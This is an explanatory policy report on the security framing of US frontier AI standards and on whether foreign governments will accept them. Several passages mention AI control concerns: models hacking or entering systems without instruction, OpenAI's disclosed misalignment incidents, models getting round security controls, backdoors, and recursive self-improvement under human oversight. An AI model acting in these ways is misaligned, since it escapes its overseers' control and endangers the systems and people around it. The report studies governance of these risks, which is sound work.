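# National security framing of AI standards and the international acceptance of US-led frameworks

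## What AI standards are and how the United States tied them to security

A technical standard is an agreed document that sets out how to measure, build, test or manage something. Standards set the size of a shipping container, the format of a Wi-Fi signal and the way a laboratory reports the strength of steel. Standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are much newer, and few exist for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. American companies build most of those models. Since 2025 the US government has treated writing standards for frontier AI as part of a contest with rival states, especially China, and as preparation for artificial general intelligence (AGI) or something beyond it. AGI usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though researchers dispute the definition.

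People dispute whether other countries will adopt standards that come out of such a contest, and whether those countries would be right to regard the standards as legitimate. They also dispute whether binding standards for American developers alone would give those developers' rivals an advantage. Both disputes depend on distinctions that are easy to blur and on what the US government has actually adopted.

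### Standards and regulations

A firm may ignore a standard unless a law or contract obliges it to comply, whereas a regulation comes from a public authority that can punish breaches. World Trade Organization law also distinguishes the two by whether compliance is mandatory. A standard can become mandatory, for example when a legislature writes it into a statute or an agency makes compliance a condition of a licence. It is then an enforceable standard, meaning that a public authority can make developers follow it and punish breaches.

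AI standards also differ in what they specify. A measurement standard specifies how to measure something. To compare the hacking ability of two models, for example, testers have to agree on which tasks the models attempt, with what tools, over how many tries, and what counts as success. The benchmark of cyber capability that President Trump ordered in June 2026 is meant to be a standard of this kind. A process standard covers how an organisation works. ISO/IEC 42001, which the two main international standards organisations published in 2023, is a well-known example. A company that follows it assigns responsibility for its AI systems, assesses their risks and periodically reviews its arrangements, but its models don't have to reach any particular score. A threshold standard sets the level at which some consequence follows. Under the June 2026 order, the director of the National Security Agency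 (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, decides how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model".

Governments can adopt one kind of AI standard without adopting the others, which helps international acceptance. Two governments can run the same test and set different passing scores, so a measurement standard commits a foreign government to less than a threshold does. A process standard is undemanding in another way, since a company can comply with it fully and still release a dangerous model.

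### Security framing

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, is the usual starting point in international relations for defining security framing. It defines a "securitising move" as presenting an issue as a threat to the survival of something valued, the "referent object", which may be a state, a nation or sometimes an economy. An official who makes this move claims a right to measures outside the ordinary rules of politics, such as secrecy or emergency powers. This is more than mentioning danger, which nearly every safety rule does. Securitisation succeeds when the relevant audience accepts the claim. Buzan and his colleagues were wary of securitisation and thought it generally better to keep issues within normal debate.

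This report uses the idea more loosely for standards, because framing them in terms of security need not lead to an emergency. Security framing here means presenting standards chiefly as a way to protect a state against threats and rivals, rather than to protect consumers, rights or trade. Standards can be framed this way to a greater or lesser degree.

The part of the theory most worth keeping is its attention to audience, because a security argument's success with Americans is weak evidence that it will succeed abroad. A US president who says the country must lead in AI is speaking to American voters, legislators and companies, and his referent object, the thing to be protected, is the United States. A standards official in Brasília or Seoul may find the threat convincing, since a model that helps someone make a pathogen endangers Brazil and South Korea too. But she may also notice that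 nobody has included her own country among the things worth protecting.

### Acceptance and legitimacy

Acceptance can be observed when other governments, standards bodies or firms adopt or recognise a standard. Legitimacy is the belief, or the justified claim, that whoever made the standard had the right to make it. In "The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions" (2006), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane distinguish the belief from the justified claim, because people can believe an institution has the right to rule when it doesn't, or fail to believe it when it does.

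A standard can gain acceptance without legitimacy. An exporter that needs American customers will follow an American standard whatever it thinks of the people who wrote it. A practice that spreads this way, through market power and without formal adoption by a standards body, is a de facto standard. Its acceptance probably lasts only as long as that market power does.

Political scientists who study the European Union distinguish three grounds of legitimacy that also apply to standards. Fritz Scharpf separated government by the people from government for the people, and Vivien Schmidt later added the quality of the process in between. A standard has legitimacy by participation if the people it affects had a say in writing it. It has legitimacy by procedure if drafts are open, reasons are published and people can object. It has legitimacy by results if it works, as when a test correctly identifies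 a dangerous model. A standard can do well on one of these grounds and badly on another. For example, a secret test of hacking ability might be the most accurate in the world, but foreign experts could not check it.

Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, applies similar tests in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. He expects the leading American developers to form a self-regulatory organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers. He argues that the Authority earned its legitimacy through its thousands of members and an independent board with public-interest directors. Six AI companies that define safety for themselves and choose their own judges would lack that legitimacy, and he thinks no one would trust them. He would add AI deployers from finance and health care,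 government laboratories and public-interest groups to the organisation, and would give allied bodies such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute a forum for feedback. That is a limited role, since allies could comment on an American standard but he does not propose to give them a vote.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

American policy initially described the risks of AI in terms broader than security. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), President Biden's executive order of October that year, lists fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, harm to workers, weaker competition and, last, risks to national security among the dangers of irresponsible AI in its opening section. Days after the order, his administration announced the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology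 (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency.

Security was always part of this work. In late 2024 the institute started a joint task force with defence and intelligence agencies to test models for national-security risks. Biden's order also used the Defense Production Act, a security law from the Korean War, to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. This requirement was probably the closest thing to an enforceable federal standard that frontier developers had faced.

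Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). The policy's three stated purposes were national security, human flourishing and economic competitiveness. He gave his advisers on science, AI and national security 180 days to write an action plan.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* quotes him complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and then promising that the new center would keep commercial systems "secure to our national security standards". He rejected security as a reason to regulate American companies but kept it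 as a reason to test their models. FedScoop judged that the center's main role stayed more or less the same, which seems fair as a description of its daily work.

The larger change was in the purpose of the work. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, describes an apparent shift from AI safety, such as building human values into systems, to AI security, such as protecting AI from cyberattack.

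The second renaming came in autumn 2026, after Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's general AI page, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), still carries its original publication date, but NIST last modified it on 30 September 2026, the day after the order. This time the center's job did not change, and its page repeats the tasks from the Commerce Department's June 2025 announcement almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

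### CAISSI's mandate, clause by clause

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists six tasks. The first is ordinary standards work. The center works with other parts of NIST to develop guidelines and best practices to "measure and improve the security" of AI systems, and it helps industry write voluntary standards. It has no power to issue rules. This task is narrower than NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, which covered fairness, privacy and transparency as well as security. CAISSI's brief leaves out the first three, though other NIST staff may still work on them.

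The center also makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and leads unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security. It is meant to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" favors risks that can be shown in a test, such as a model finding a software flaw or supplying a missing step towards a toxin. It is much harder to demonstrate in a laboratory that a future system would escape human control, or that AI will damage employment. "Such as" leaves the list open, though, so the center could add to it without a new mandate.

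A third task is to compare the capabilities of American and adversary systems, track the adoption of foreign systems and assess the state of international competition. This is closer to intelligence analysis than to measurement science. One recent product is an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026.

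The next task is to search adversaries' systems for security flaws and "malign foreign influence", including backdoors and other covert behaviour. This clause does not cover backdoors in American models, although the comparison of capabilities includes those models. A ministry in a third country choosing between a Chinese model and an American one would want both checked for backdoors.

CAISSI develops its methods with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. This makes practical sense because those departments have much of the expertise on chemical agents and cyber weapons. But it also means that outsiders may be unable to see part of the basis for the tests.

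The last clause directs CAISSI to represent US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and to work with NIST staff "to ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". On a mild reading, "dominance" is a blunt word for what every large economy attempts when it sends experts to a standards committee to promote its own methods. On a harsher reading, one office examines other countries' models, lobbies against their laws and seeks control of the rules that all of them would share. The wording allows both readings, and both are hard to reconcile with legitimacy by participation, because an international standard that one member dominates can't easily be described as joint work.

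### The AI Action Plan and the refusal of global governance

In July 2025, the White House published the plan that Trump had asked for, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Fudan University, in Shanghai, summarizes the plan's agenda as innovation, infrastructure and international AI diplomacy, but the plan's own heading for the international part adds "and Security".

That part proposes exporting the full American AI "stack" (hardware, models, software, applications and standards) to countries willing to join an American AI alliance. It also sets out the administration's complaint that too many efforts at the United Nations, the OECD, the G7 and similar bodies favoured burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or were influenced by Chinese companies that wanted to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The plan directs the State and Commerce Departments to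 use American positions in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to promote innovation and American values and to counter authoritarian influence. It also has CAISI test frontier systems for national-security risks.

American standards would thus spread in two ways, through committees and inside exported products. The administration seems to put more faith in the products. The White House site *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* predicts that whoever builds the largest ecosystem "will set the global standards" and collect the economic and security rewards. The line adapts one from the Action Plan, which described the rewards as economic and military. In this theory of de facto standards, acceptance comes from market size and does not depend on legitimacy.

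In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The administration still wants global AI standards. The two positions are compatible because a standards body publishes documents that states and firms may choose whether to adopt. But Kratsios appealed to the independence and sovereignty of nations, and any government that dislikes an American standard can make the same appeal.

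### The June 2026 order on advanced AI

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. In it, he credits American leadership partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and acknowledges that advanced AI brings new national-security considerations. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), places the order in a series that starts with the removal of Biden's "overreaching and harmful" policies. Most of the order is about defending networks. Agencies must harden government systems, and the Treasury must form a clearinghouse through which companies and operators of critical infrastructure find and repair software vulnerabilities.

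Its third section comes closest to standard-setting. Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cyber-defence agency CISA 60 days to consult NIST and others and set up a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA's director then determines the threshold for a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model under development meets it. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", and can help to choose those partners. The section ends with a clause that it must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

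The measurement and the threshold are not set out in a public document. Officials may share assessments with developers "as appropriate", but foreign laboratories cannot read the test and so cannot repeat it. Secrecy has a real justification, since a published list of hacking tasks would help both attackers and developers who want to train their models to pass. But it also prevents the most consequential American measurement of frontier AI from becoming an international standard in its present form. NIST, which has the long record of open standards work, is only one of the agencies that the lead departments consult.

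According to the Congressional Research Service, the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, officials draw the criteria too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a related memorandum that directs the security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to national-security staff. The government therefore examines these models and is also keen to use them, and a sceptical foreign regulator is likely to take that interest into account when reading the review results.

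### "Super Intelligence", the accord and the Force

Public concern about AI safety had grown by late September 2026, and Trump responded on the 29th with Executive Order 14434. The order, published by the White House as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), requires the executive branch to use the terms "Super Intelligence" and "SI" as far as the law permits. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* quotes the rationale that the new term better captures the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. The article also notes that the term could cause confusion, because researchers already use "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms people at every conceivable task.

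The term "Super Intelligence" in CAISSI's title adds little legally. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the term for now means what "artificial intelligence" means in an existing statute, which is roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set. That definition covers even a spam filter. The title suggests standards for machines beyond human ability, but the agency's legal subject is AI in general. This mismatch is a handicap for an agency that wants its terms adopted abroad, because the international committees write about artificial intelligence and a standard needs a clear scope before anyone can comply with it.

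Trump ordered his science adviser to propose, within 60 days, a statutory definition of "Super Intelligence" and to say whether it should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of AI. The period ended on 28 November 2026 with no sign of a published text. The adviser may have delivered one privately, since Arnold & Porter note that the order does not say whether the proposal must be published. Only Congress could make a proposal law. On the day of the deadline, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*, Trump announced that the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term mandatory, but did not explain for whom or how.

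The White House Accord on Super Intelligence dates from the same day as the renaming order. Trump signed the single page with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Arnold & Porter describe four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and that keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways;
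- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that problems are fixed;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

The accord looks like an outline of a process standard. It creates offices and reporting lines, but neither law firm's account mentions a test that a model must pass or a level of capability at which a company must stop. The companies may supply those later, since the accord encourages them to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". The Council on Foreign Relations article treats this as an overlooked concession by Trump. The accord goes beyond CAISSI's mandate in one respect, since a model that breaks into systems without being instructed to is a control problem as well as a security problem.

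On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, an interagency group under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Choosing an intelligence chief frames AI as a security matter, and Clayton explained the effort in terms of rivalry. The Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal, quotes him as saying, "The risk of not being first is high." He argued that being second would increase the dangers from adversaries, while being first would make it easier to deal with them. Officials cited in the same report said the Force will leave risk management mainly to industry. Clayton's background also suggests this approach, because he once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the stockbrokers' self-regulatory body.

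*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the Force formally adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. The White House had not released details of the charter, so its contents come from press accounts. According to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the final report is to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the consequences of excessive regulation. The Force will also examine whether the law should require laboratories to tell the government about breaches, hacks and attempts to get round their safeguards. Crowell & Moring's list of outsiders the Force will work with includes consumers, public-interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, but no foreign governments.

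No report or standard from the Force had come to light by late November 2026. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Force's leaders warning AI companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". At the October meeting, the members agreed to commission a study from the President's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", but they discussed no new laws or rules. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and vice chair of the Force, is to build a system for laboratories to report incidents. If the 120 days run from the adoption of the charter, they end on 12 February 2027, though the charter allows for an extension.

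### What is voluntary and what a public authority can enforce

None of the instruments that Trump has adopted for frontier standards binds a developer directly.

| Instrument | Who has to act | Penalty for a developer that does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI guidelines and testing agreements | Developers that choose to take part | None |
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Federal agencies | None |
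| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Agencies must build the framework; developers may join | None; the order gives no authority for licensing |
| Executive Order 14434 (September 2026) | Federal agencies, in their wording | None |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Six companies, by their own promise | None in the accord itself |
| Super Intelligence Force charter (October 2026) | The Force's members | None |

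Trump has called the accord "morally binding", which concedes that it is not legally binding. Arnold & Porter describe several ways it could still acquire legal effects. Regulators or private parties could treat a broken public commitment as an unfair or deceptive practice. The Securities and Exchange Commission could act if a listed company's departure from its commitment amounts to a material misrepresentation. Customers can copy the four layers into contracts, and courts or insurers may come to see them as reasonable care, even for companies that never signed. The signatories wrote that it may "over time" make sense to turn the steps into law.

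Other parts of the policy are compulsory. Under the June order, CISA issues binding directives on cyber defence, but only to civilian federal agencies. The attorney general is to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing criminal statutes. In November the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes it as coordinating civil and criminal enforcement against misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and other wrongdoers. The task force absorbed a unit set up in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws, so part of its enforcement effort goes into removing rules on American developers. In June the administration also used export law to cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models. On this record, the government has used security to justify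 coercion against outsiders and wrongdoers more readily than to justify general duties on the companies that build the models.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the Force had no durable strategy backed by congressional authority. A general duty on developers would most likely need a statute, which the November 2026 midterm elections made more likely but still difficult to pass. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, puts the Democrats at 250 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. He wants binding rules and thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes there and 290 in the House, which he expects to be hard at present levels of concern unless the bill's sponsors weaken it. He sees better chances for narrower bipartisan measures,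 such as requiring companies to secure their model weights against Chinese theft before they train more powerful models.

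## The case that US security standards can win acceptance abroad

A foreign government that examined this record would find no binding American rule to copy, a classified benchmark it cannot read, and a standards center with orders to ensure US dominance. It might adopt American standards all the same. OpenAI, the policy analyst Martijn Rasser, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS, a Washington think tank) and the White House each supply part of the argument for thinking so. It has four premises:

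- The gravest risks of frontier AI cross borders, so other states share an interest in controlling them.
- Most of the leading models, the expertise and the access needed for testing are in the United States.
- A standard that only measures dangerous capabilities raises fewer disputes about values than broad rules on rights or speech.
- American products spread American practices, even where no foreign standards body adopts them.

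Shared dangers, US expertise and a narrow focus on measurement could persuade a government that an American standard is worth adopting. Even if they don't, US market power could still lead to the standard's adoption.

### OpenAI's proposal of 21 September 2026

OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* asked the United States to lead other countries in writing global technical standards for frontier models. It came out two days before the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, briefed the UN Security Council. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), a Greek account of the proposal, lists three problems that OpenAI wants the standards to solve: national rules on evaluation and reporting differ, countries that move separately find it hard to act on a common problem, and expertise in building advanced models is unevenly spread.

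OpenAI's proposed standards work would start from the existing AI safety institutes in Australia, Canada, Germany, France, Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and the United Kingdom. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) says standard-setting would run through CAISI, as CAISSI was then called, and national industry bodies. In OpenAI's post *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, each institute would build its own expertise and evaluate models, and the network would then agree on methods and recognise evidence it trusts. OpenAI wants the institutes to consult developers of open and closed models, independent experts and academics. It cites as precedents aviation and financial stability, where countries share technical standards but keep their own legal authority.

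OpenAI suggests common standards in three areas, beginning with recursive self-improvement (RSI), by which it means AI doing a growing share of the research behind the next generation of models. Institutes would measure progress in the relevant abilities and how much autonomous research happens inside an AI company. OpenAI holds that fully autonomous RSI "is not happening today," that nobody should pursue it until it is safe, and that the decision to proceed should depend on human control and informed democratic choices.

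Measuring recursive self-improvement (RSI) requires a definition, and the companies don't share one. Two laboratories could therefore do the same work and disagree about whether it counts as RSI. Mint's *AI could become ‘a danger to people’* cites the Associated Press as reporting that some developers count any use of AI feedback to improve models, while others count only systems that work towards improvement fully autonomously. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in the same article that RSI on the broad definition has gone on for years, because engineers use existing models to write code for new ones. OpenAI says that RSI on the narrow definition has not started.

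The next area is human oversight, where a standard would specify which automated research processes must trigger immediate review by a person. The last is incident reporting, for which NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* describes common severity levels, reporting thresholds, and secure channels through which governments and operators of critical infrastructure would exchange warnings. In *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* (Curi, 2026), an OpenAI official said the standards should cover incidents in testing as well as in the real world. A scheme limited to products on sale would not have covered the models involved in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code, because they were unreleased OpenAI models under test.

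Severity levels also have a diplomatic use. The weekend before the proposal, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that reached the level of a national-security risk. Such a promise would mean little if the two governments graded incidents differently. Five days earlier, OpenAI had offered a framework for disclosing incidents and reported six of its own that were previously undisclosed. But The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says that, under this framework, OpenAI's senior safety and alignment leaders decide which reports need further investigation. The company said it would develop more objective criteria with other developers, standards bodies and regulators.

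OpenAI ruled out "licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements" as part of the global standards. Each government would decide whether and how to put the standards into its own law. This makes the proposal easier for governments to accept, and it fits the Trump administration's rejection of global governance. However, a government could endorse every document without changing anything it does.

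At home, OpenAI had asked for more. Its September demands included mandatory monitoring for misalignment, prompt written notice when a model gets round security controls, and alignment evaluations that a model must pass before deployment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. The two positions are compatible if the international standard defines the test and national law requires models to pass it before deployment. OpenAI's position on that requirement has varied, however. Its June 2026 blueprint for federal law would have made the center's evaluations mandatory for the most capable models. But it would not have let the center approve or block deployments, as the newsletter writer thezvi notes in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*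 centers its critique on the lack of that power.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in its proposal. It sells its models in many countries, and one set of tests costs less to satisfy than ten. It would also avoid licensing delays, and it would be among the companies that know enough to help write the tests, which later and smaller competitors would then have to pass. The analyst Gogia, quoted by longform.social on OpenAI's ideas for federal rules, warned that such governance can become "a moat dressed as maturity". Amir, in *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, suspected that OpenAI wrote an earlier statement of its plans mainly to look magnanimous before a stock-market listing. These motives don't make the proposal wrong, and a company interested only in avoiding rules would hardly have asked Congress for mandatory ones, but they give foreign governments a reason to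 ask who would sit on the industry bodies. Curi expects industry recommendations to weigh heavily in the US approach to China as well.

### Dangers that cross borders

A model that helps someone design a pathogen or break into a hospital network endangers even countries that have no AI developer. Those countries can't remove the danger by regulating their own companies, so they have a direct interest in knowing what foreign models can do. They would learn more from a common measurement than from incompatible national reports.

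Competition strengthens this interest. OpenAI has said that commercial and national rivalry creates incentives that are hard to escape, and that an international organisation should ultimately help coordinate the leading AI efforts. In the autumn it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety. It says this weakened its competitive position somewhat, and it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They want the standards to be shared to avoid putting "those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage", as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

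But a shared danger gives states a reason to want some common standard, not necessarily the American one. In "Global Communications and National Power" (1991), Stephen Krasner analysed cases in which states all prefer a common arrangement to none but disagree about which to have. The outcome then tends to follow power. Suppose Japan wants a common test built on Japanese methods but would rather have one built on American methods than none at all. It will accept the American test if nothing else is on offer, but will hold out if it expects a better bargain.

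Another difficulty is that China is not on OpenAI's list of institutes, although Rasser thinks Chinese companies may not be far behind the most capable American models. If common standards are needed because dangers cross borders, the absence of the main rival developer is a large gap.

Supporters can reply that standards often begin in a small group, and that waiting for China's agreement would leave everyone without a measure. The bilateral dialogue could cover incident notification, the most urgent part, without agreement on the rest. This argument is fair for governments that cannot test frontier models themselves, since even an imperfect American measurement would improve on what they have. It is weaker for Britain and Japan, which have their own testing institutes and some choice of partners.

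### American models, expertise and access

OpenAI argues that the United States is "well positioned to lead" because its AI industry is at the frontier and it is central to networks of finance, trade, defence and technology. In its June blueprint, OpenAI added that the federal government has resources no company can replicate, such as classified intelligence, expertise on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and secure computing. Testers need these resources. For instance, to judge whether a model gives real help with a nerve agent, they have to know which steps are hard, and much of that knowledge is secret.

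Rasser (2026) makes a similar case from the allies' side in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. The frontier models that allies deploy are overwhelmingly American. Most allied institutes do measurement science, he writes, but lack the model access, computing power and security-cleared staff for a full review of a frontier model. CAISI had carried out more than 40 evaluations by July 2026 and had pre-deployment agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

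The weakness here is that American companies have far more expertise than the American government. By Rasser's own figures, the center had about 30 staff and had received about $30 million in total since 2024, and its spending was roughly a tenth of its British counterpart's. Sexton, in *Check Before Launch*, gives the center's budget as $15 million and judges that too little to assess models systematically. An ally that wants competent public testers might reasonably turn to Britain first. Dependence on American models can also push a government away from American standards. Rasser acknowledges that allies are "routing around the United States" because they find its export decisions unpredictable and increasingly see them as weapons. In June, the Commerce Department's restriction on foreign access had taken two Anthropic models offline worldwide for 18 days.

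Rasser, a vice president at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy group, wants Congress to create an independent AI security review agency that allies could trust, with the center as its technical core. Developers would submit frontier models for a 30-day review before release, and outside evaluators would validate the results. He expects most of the review to run alongside the adversarial testing that laboratories already do, so it would add little delay.

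For an acute threat, the agency could open a 72-hour emergency review. Since nobody can evaluate a frontier model from scratch in three days, reviewers would check one specific claim, such as a reported way round a safeguard, against the baseline they already held from the earlier review. They could then impose a temporary order, and would have to publish or file a full written determination within 30 days. The remedies rise with the danger:

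| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A narrow way round a safeguard | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people who would misuse the model | Conditional release, narrower access, more logging |
| A high-risk capability whose safeguards users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access, required fixes |
| An acute threat to national security | Emergency order, classified review, escalation across agencies |

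The government would bear the burden of proof throughout. An order would lapse if officials missed a deadline, and courts could review it. To keep industry and politicians from taking control of the agency, Rasser proposes fixed and staggered terms for its leaders, public appropriations instead of industry fees, several competing evaluators, and unclassified findings. The agency would also expire on a set date unless Congress reauthorised it. He cites an estimate of about $84 million a year for a properly equipped center and a separate proposal of $100 million.

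He thinks allies would gain visibility into systems they already use, and their companies would avoid repeating compliance work in every country. Governments would first recognise one another's security evaluations, then agree on common test standards, and much later align their export controls. He would begin with the ten governments in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, which CAISI set up in 2024, and add India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan.

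The proposal answers the complaint about unpredictability well, because an ally could read the rules, see the deadlines and know what evidence an order required. But Congress would have to create the proposed agency, and Rasser agrees with critics that the present center is politically exposed. His safeguards also rely on American courts, auditors and legislators, so a foreign ministry would benefit from them only as long as those institutions enforced them.

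### Measuring dangerous capabilities

Governments disagree deeply about what a chatbot may say about religion, a ruling party or a minority, but less about whether it should help a stranger make a toxin. They can test for that ability without settling their other differences. The center's emphasis on demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks fits this reasoning, as does OpenAI's decision to leave legal consequences to national governments.

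In CSIS's *Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance*, Ian Reynolds extends the idea to military and diplomatic uses of AI. He observes that the AI Action Plan calls for the United States to test frontier models at home and promote its standards abroad but does not coherently connect the two, which shared benchmarks could do. Experts from interested states would build tests of whether models tend to recommend escalation in foreign-policy decisions. Other benchmarks would check that an AI system used in nuclear early warning performs as expected and has safeguards against accidental launch. Lawyers could help test whether systems comply with the laws of war.

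Reynolds treats these tests as confidence-building measures, planned steps that reduce the chance of hostilities and build trust between states. His precedent is the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to such measures for nuclear weapons despite their rivalry. A military that uses AI has its own reasons to want the system to work, and neither side benefits if the other's early-warning system mistakes a flock of birds for a missile.

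But even narrow measurement involves choices about values. If security agencies choose which dangers to test for, they will probably leave out harms that matter more in other countries. Reynolds's escalation benchmark would need a rule on whether a naval blockade counts as escalation or as a restrained alternative to an attack, and the state imposing the blockade may disagree with the state under it. OpenAI's oversight standard raises a similar problem, because how much AI research people should leave to machines is partly a political choice.

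A measurement can also be free of controversial values and still be unsuitable as a standard. As a basis for its proposed capability limits, OpenAI favours perplexity, in combination with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the text has N tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model gave the i-th token probability pᵢ, the formula is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

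A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, but the score depends on how the model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models give the same passage the same overall probability, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 150. If the first has a perplexity of 10, the second has one of about 4.6, even though it predicts the passage no better. Testers can correct for this by counting characters instead of tokens, but they would still have to agree on which text to use.

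OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

Supporters of narrow standards can answer that these are reasons to build the tests jointly and publish the methods where it is safe, and that disputes over what to include in a hacking benchmark are still easier to resolve than disputes over free speech. That seems right, and this is probably the premise, of the four, most likely to be accepted abroad. But it supports the jointly written tests Reynolds describes much more than the classified benchmark Trump ordered in June. Reynolds also recognises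 that joint authorship would not solve the problem of verification, since states may hide systems that perform badly or decline to take part to avoid revealing what they have. He hopes that, through repeated dealings, states would see their common interest and agreements would become easier to enforce.

### How a large market exports its rules

The White House is relying mainly on exports to spread American standards. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* describes a related process that begins inside the United States. It says that frontier-safety legislation in California, New York and Illinois is converging on a national standard, which would lay the foundation for a US-led global framework.

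The political scientist David Vogel named this way that rules spread the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). For decades federal law let California set stricter exhaust limits than the rest of the country. Carmakers that wanted to sell there had to build cleaner cars, other states copied the limits, and Congress later tightened the national ones. German manufacturers that already made cleaner cars for the American market then had reason to support stricter rules in Europe, because those rules would burden their competitors more.

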